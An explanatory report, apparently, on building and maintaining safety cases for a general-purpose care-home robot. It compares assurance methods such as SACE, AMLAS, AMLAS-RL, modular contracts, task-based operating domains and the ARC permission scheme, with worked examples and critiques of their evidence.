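| Justification | Why dealing with hazards one by one is adequate here |
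| Solution (evidence) | Results of 300 tests of the lock that holds the blade in its sheath |

The author splits the top claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The reasoning that links the claims and evidence needs as much scrutiny as the evidence itself. The 300 lock tests support the claim "the blade cuts nobody in the corridor" only if the robot always sheathes the blade before leaving the storeroom, which is a separate claim.

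### SACE, for the whole robot

The University of York publishes two methods for building such safety cases. One of them, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), covers the whole machine and its surroundings in eight stages.

| Stage | Work on the care-home robot |
|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | State what the robot does by itself, where, and around whom |
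| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Find the decisions that could hurt someone |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Set rules for the whole robot, such as when it must stop |
| 4. Safety requirements | Divide those rules among the base, arms, sensors and software |
| 5. Design | Justify that the chosen design can meet the requirements |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Look for dangers that the design itself introduces |
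| 7. Operation outside the context | Show that the robot notices when it has left the stated conditions, and stays safe |
| 8. Verification | Check that the finished robot meets the requirements |

Stage 1 depends on choosing the right level of detail. A description that lists only "doors" leaves out that a lidar may not detect a glass one. One that lists only "people" leaves out that a collision that might bruise an adult might break a small child's bones.

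In stage 2, the analyst lists the combinations of what is true, what the robot believes and what it could do for each decision. For the cup, the decision is whether to let go. The resident either has hold of the cup or does not, the robot believes one or the other, and it can release the cup or keep its grip, which makes eight combinations. The worst is when the robot releases a hot drink while wrongly believing that the resident is holding it. Keeping its grip can also cause a spill if the resident is already pulling.

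This analysis requires a list of decisions. A VLA that outputs 50 movement commands a second has no step labelled "decide to let go", so the analyst has to define the decisions and check that the network's behaviour fits them. The analyst cannot do this for a task that nobody has thought of.

Hawkins and colleagues limit SACE to work done before deployment. They also assume prior agreement on what "sufficiently safe" means, which is one of the harder questions for a care home.

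### AMLAS, for the learned part

The companion method, AMLAS, deals with a single component trained on data. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the method's six stages using a car's stop-sign detector as an example.

In the scoping stage, engineers state the component's safety requirement in ordinary engineering terms. The detector must detect a stop sign in 95% of the video frames that contain one within 80 metres. Engineers then translate this into a measure suited to machine learning, such as a minimum score of 0.90 for "mean average precision", which accounts for missed signs, false alarms and errors in position. The detector must also reach this score in rain, fog and glare.

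In the data stage, engineers check whether the training images are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In the example, the images come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain, so engineers have to remove signs that British roads don't have. During the learning stage, the developers record why they chose each model and setting. Verification then uses deliberately difficult data that the developers have not worked with. In the deployment stage, engineers check that the car still meets its safety requirements with the detector installed.

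Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS for components such as image classifiers, not for generative models. It fits a VLA badly because the VLA's job is too broad for a single requirement like the one for stop signs. The maker also often can't inspect the data used to train the VLA's backbone, and so could not complete the data stage. AMLAS would suit a smaller network beside the VLA, such as one that judges whether a resident has hold of the cup.

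### AMLAS-RL, for learning by trial and error

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. The software generates its own data as it learns, so there is no fixed dataset to check. The data stage instead produces a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers do not see while they build the system.

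Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones. The verifiers ran 500 trials from random positions and 250 from positions near the obstacle.

| Measure | Limit | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.5 steps | 23.5 steps |
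| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle failed two of its three requirements when it started near the obstacle, and Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the data stage. The passes are also less certain than they look. The 60.8% rate comes from 500 trials, which gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the true rate could be below 60%. The requirement on unsafe zones limits every journey to 20 steps, but the team measured the average, and an average of 15.5 could include many journeys over the limit.

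### What six regulatory and assurance bodies want to see

On 2 September 2024 the robotics centre CRADLE brought together six British bodies that cover workplace safety, nuclear power, railways, shipping, the environment and aviation. They discussed inspection robots, which mostly work away from the public. Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025) report the discussions in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, without saying which body made which point.

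The participants wanted a safety case from the early stages of design, with a systematic hazard analysis and proof that the designers had considered several options. The case should state its assumptions and cover fallback modes as well as normal work. They also wanted evidence that operators can step in, that the maker has considered foreseeable misuse, and that the AI and the safety systems are independent of each other. Testing should combine simulation with physical trials and start in restricted places before wider use. The amount of evidence should match the complexity of the robot's job.

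The report lists new or changed functions as a difficulty, along with the reuse of robots for tasks beyond their original safety limits. An inspection robot is put to a new use only occasionally, with the support of a project team, whereas the owner of a general-purpose robot may give it a new use by speaking a sentence.

A group discussing nuclear inspection suggested limiting safety claims to the autonomous parts of the system and using proven technology for the rest. This would also help in the care home, because braking and locking a blade do not need a neural network.

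### One robot, three tasks

The care-home case needs some claims for every task and others for only one.

| Claim | Laundry | Cups | Packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base and arms do not hit anyone hard enough to injure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robot does not tip over | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It stops when someone presses the button or comes too close | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The load does not block the scanners or trail on the floor | Yes | | |
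| The drink is cool enough and suits the resident who gets it | | Yes | |
| The robot lets go only when the resident has hold of the cup | | Yes | |
| The blade is out only over the bench, with nobody in reach | | | Yes |
| The blade is locked away before the robot leaves the storeroom | | | Yes |

The shared claims still depend on the tasks, because a heavy load lengthens the stopping distance. Suppose a robot moving at 0.8 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, stops within 0.24 m when empty and 0.40 m with a full laundry basket. The shared claim therefore has to cover the heaviest permitted load, as in "stops within 0.40 m with up to 10 kg".

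Hot drinks create the opposite problem, because hard braking spills them. If the robot brakes at only 0.8 m/s² while carrying a cup, it needs 0.48 m to stop, which violates the shared claim. At 0.7 m/s it would stop within 0.38 m. With a lower speed limit, the cup task can therefore rely on the shared evidence without changes to the collision argument.

Later changes reopen different parts of the case.

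| Change | Claims to reopen | Claims that can stand |
|---|---|---|
| New tool, such as scissors in place of the blade | Cutting and storage; tipping if the tool exceeds the stated load | Letting go of cups; keeping laundry off the floor |
| New room, such as a dining room with glass doors | Collision and stopping for every task done there; tipping if there is a ramp | The strength of the blade's lock |
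| New user group, such as residents with dementia | Both cup claims, and shared claims that assume people won't grab an arm | Measured braking distances |
| Model update | Every claim that relies on the policy, such as when to let go of a cup | Claims that rest only on separate scanners, brakes and locks |

Model updates are likely to be the most frequent of these changes, so they largely determine how much work it takes to maintain the safety case. If the policy decides when to sheathe the blade, the claim that it does so in time must be reassessed for every new version. This isn't necessary if a mechanical interlock keeps the storeroom door shut until the blade is in its sheath, because the interlock doesn't depend on the model.

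### One module for each task

A modular safety case makes this separation explicit. Hodge, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context*, connect the modules with contracts of the form "if this condition holds, then this component shall provide this property, with this confidence". For the robot's base, a contract might state that it stops within 0.40 m if the load is under 10 kg and the floor is dry. Engineers can replace a component without re-evaluating the whole system as long as the new one meets the contract.

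Hodge and colleagues tried this on two small laboratory vehicles, which had to stop before a danger zone when a radio positioning system detected that they were too close. They ran nine configurations 50 times each. Only two configurations stopped in time on every run, both at the lower speed of 0.093 m/s. At that speed, a vehicle failed to stop in time when its onboard computer was also running an unrelated data program. An update with no apparent connection to safety could break a contract in the same way.

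Even the two successes give limited assurance, since 50 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. One of the published conditions also seems to be reversed. It requires a gap of at least 100 milliseconds between radio signals, but the slow vehicle failed when the gap increased to 200 milliseconds, so the condition should presumably say "at most". An engineer following a contract with that mistake could fit a part that makes the vehicle unsafe.

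The idea has some support in industry. The certification company DNV takes a modular approach in its recommended practice for systems with AI, according to *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025).

Safety-case modules written for separate tasks can miss hazards that arise when the robot switches between them. If a resident asks for a cup while the robot is cutting tape, the robot might set off with the blade still out. Three tasks allow six possible switches, and 20 tasks allow 380. A designer can avoid checking each switch by requiring every task to end in the same condition, with empty grippers and the blade locked away. The number of checks then grows only in proportion to the number of tasks, but the robot has to finish or safely abandon one task before starting the next.

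### An operational design domain that lists tasks

Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that a general-purpose AI model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risk properly without a defined set of operating conditions. Khlaaf proposes extending the operational design domain, which defines these conditions for cars, to AI systems in general. The paper deals with models such as GPT-3, but the argument applies at least as strongly to robots that can physically injure people.

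For the care-home robot, the domain would list permitted combinations, such as handing lidded cups to seated residents in the lounge. SACE's stage 7 requires the robot to recognise a request outside the list. Requests in ordinary language make this difficult, because "open this for me" may refer to a parcel, a window or a bottle of pills.

Suppose 2% of requests fall outside the list and the software wrongly accepts 5% of those. One request in 1,000 then leads to a task that nobody has assessed. At 200 requests a day, this happens about every five days. An on-screen menu would avoid most of these errors. Staff would choose "hand over a cup" and use speech only to say which cup, so the learned model would no longer determine whether the robot may do the task.

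The work that comes closest to letting users add tasks safely used a real domestic robot, the Care-O-bot, in a house fitted with sensors at the University of Hertfordshire. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) reports that users could create new behaviours from existing building blocks, and that researchers provided checks for these behaviours. The checks were possible because the robot was controlled by readable rules, which a VLA doesn't have.

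### Permission that a robot can earn and lose

*ARC*, a September 2026 proposal, separates a robot's capabilities from its permissions. Each permission, called a grant, covers one robot, one class of task and one site. The care-home robot would therefore need three grants, and none would be valid in a private home. The cap on autonomy described earlier applies to physically assisting a person, and clinical actions have a stricter cap (A1, assisted execution).

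How a robot learns also limits the level of autonomy it can reach. A robot with frozen software or controlled updates can reach A4 at most, and one that learns on site can reach A3 at most. If it learns from a whole fleet, it can reach only A2 unless each site controls its own updates.

A grant is provisional at first. In the proposal's care-home example, a meal-delivery robot can work with less supervision after at least 400 supervised hours, if it has had no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours and has no unresolved minor injury or near miss. It must also follow its fallback procedure correctly at least 98% of the time. Any later minor injury or near miss suspends the grant and automatically lowers the robot by one level. An injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, revokes the grant.

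Automatic demotion is the most attractive part of the scheme because it doesn't depend on a manager being willing to take a useful robot out of service. But it may also tempt staff not to report near misses.

The numbers are harder to defend. The limit allows one intervention in 400 hours. For a robot with that record, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is almost 1.2 interventions per 100 hours, nearly five times the limit. Accumulating 400 hours is also impractical for short tasks. If opening a package takes two minutes, the robot would have to open 12,000 packages, which would take 20 months at 20 a day.

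The caps on contact also fail to account for the danger of the blade, because they depend on how closely a task requires the robot to touch people, and opening a package requires no contact. The rule would therefore allow the robot more autonomy when opening a package with a blade than when helping someone out of a chair. Wybe Labs, the company that created ARC, describes the thresholds as unvalidated and the whole scheme as a proposal for testing.

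### Cases that change with operating data

McGeorge and Glomsrud note that UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, written mainly for self-driving vehicles, requires an assurance case for the system's whole life cycle. The standard uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements that test whether a claim in the case still holds.

Suppose the care-home case includes the claim that the robot drops at most one cup in 1,000. After 3,000 handovers, the log contains nine drops. If the claim were true, the chance of nine or more drops would be less than 1 in 200, so the maker has to reopen the cup module even if nobody has been scalded.

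This corrects mistakes in the safety case for known tasks, but it offers less protection on the first day of a new task, when there are no data. Like a count of near misses, an indicator works only for events the robot can detect.

### Evidence that a computer checks

Yan and colleagues automate part of updating a safety case. Engineers model the control software in RoboChart, a language for describing robot software as states and the transitions between them. They write each requirement in a fixed sentence pattern. Software then turns the requirement into a formal statement, sends it to a suitable proof or checking program, and adds the result to the safety case.

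In the care home, such a requirement might be "when the scanner reports a person within reach of the bench, the blade shall retract". If engineers later change the model but not the requirement, the software can repeat the check automatically.

Fixed patterns also prevent errors in writing formal statements by hand. In the formulas that Imrie and colleagues published for their vehicle, the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle are swapped. As written, the formulas require a collision in at least 60% of journeys. This is probably a misprint, because the reported results make sense only with the codes switched back. But a safety case containing the same error would state the opposite of what its author meant.

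Yan and colleagues applied the method to models of a mail-delivery robot, a high-voltage controller, an underwater vehicle and a robot that removes screws from laptops. The automated steps took under 0.7 seconds in the largest example. People still needed five to ten minutes to write each requirement in the fixed pattern, about as long as an expert needs to write the formal version directly. The method would therefore save time mostly when the software changes.

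The proofs cover models of the control software, not the robots themselves. For the underwater vehicle, the team proved that the safety monitor can never reach a state from which it can do nothing further, but this doesn't establish that the vehicle avoids collisions. A VLA's behaviour does not fit into a state diagram, so in the care home this method could cover the interlocks and the switching between tasks, but not grasping a cup.

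### What has been tried on real robots

| Approach | Trials described in the sources |
|---|---|
| AMLAS | Projects in healthcare, cars and aerospace; another team applied three of its stages to a small physical car |
| AMLAS-RL | One simulated vehicle |
| Modular cases with contracts | Two small laboratory vehicles, for one stopping function |
| Task-based operational design domain | None for robots |
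| ARC | None |
| RoboChart evidence | Software models of four machines |

York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, which developed both AMLAS and SACE, says in *Safe AI and autonomous systems methodologies* that organisations in several fields, regulators and government actively use and recommend them. The centre has an interest in the methods' success, and adoption doesn't show that they make robots safer. None of the trials involved a VLA with an open-ended list of tasks. Farrell and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 workshop of about 30 researchers and practitioners, still describe the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved.

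### Do safety cases argue for a fixed conclusion?

People preparing a safety case start with the claim "the system is acceptably safe" and then look for support, which encourages them to collect favourable evidence and stop there. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the preparation of the aircraft's safety case had suffered from a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

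The York methods offer a partial defence. SACE includes a separate argument that the list of hazards is complete, which critics can challenge directly. In AMLAS-RL, independent verifiers write tests that the developers can't see. In the delivery-vehicle example, those tests produced an unwelcome result, so Imrie and colleagues recommended reviewing the training and test plans.

No product launch depended on that demonstration. A maker under pressure to launch could have added "the vehicle never starts close to an obstacle" to the context, which would have excluded the failed tests. Adding that condition would be deceptive unless the robot enforced it. An assessor should see the full history of the case, including failed tests and every narrowing of the context, and should be paid by someone other than the team that wants to ship the robot.

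### Does a list of tasks remove what buyers want?

A robot limited to three tasks seems to offer buyers little more than three simpler machines.

Much of the value of a general model is that new tasks are easy to add, and a modular safety case can preserve this. Suppose, for illustration, that the shared claims take six months to assess and each task takes one more. Three tasks then take nine months and 20 take 26, whereas 20 separate robots, at seven months each, would take 140. The saving depends on new tasks staying within the shared limits on load, speed and place.

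A module can also cover a class of tasks, but the class can be broad only where a few measurable limits control the harm. For example, "Carry any closed container under 3 kg" permits thousands of errands that nobody has listed, because the hazards depend mainly on weight, size and spillage. "Give residents whatever they ask for" is too broad for a module to cover, because the danger depends on what the object is and who receives it.

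This compromise suits a care home or factory, where a manager can request a new task and wait for its assessment. It suits a family much less well, because parents have nobody to write a module for each new chore. The maker would decide what their robot may do, and they would have to wait for the next release.
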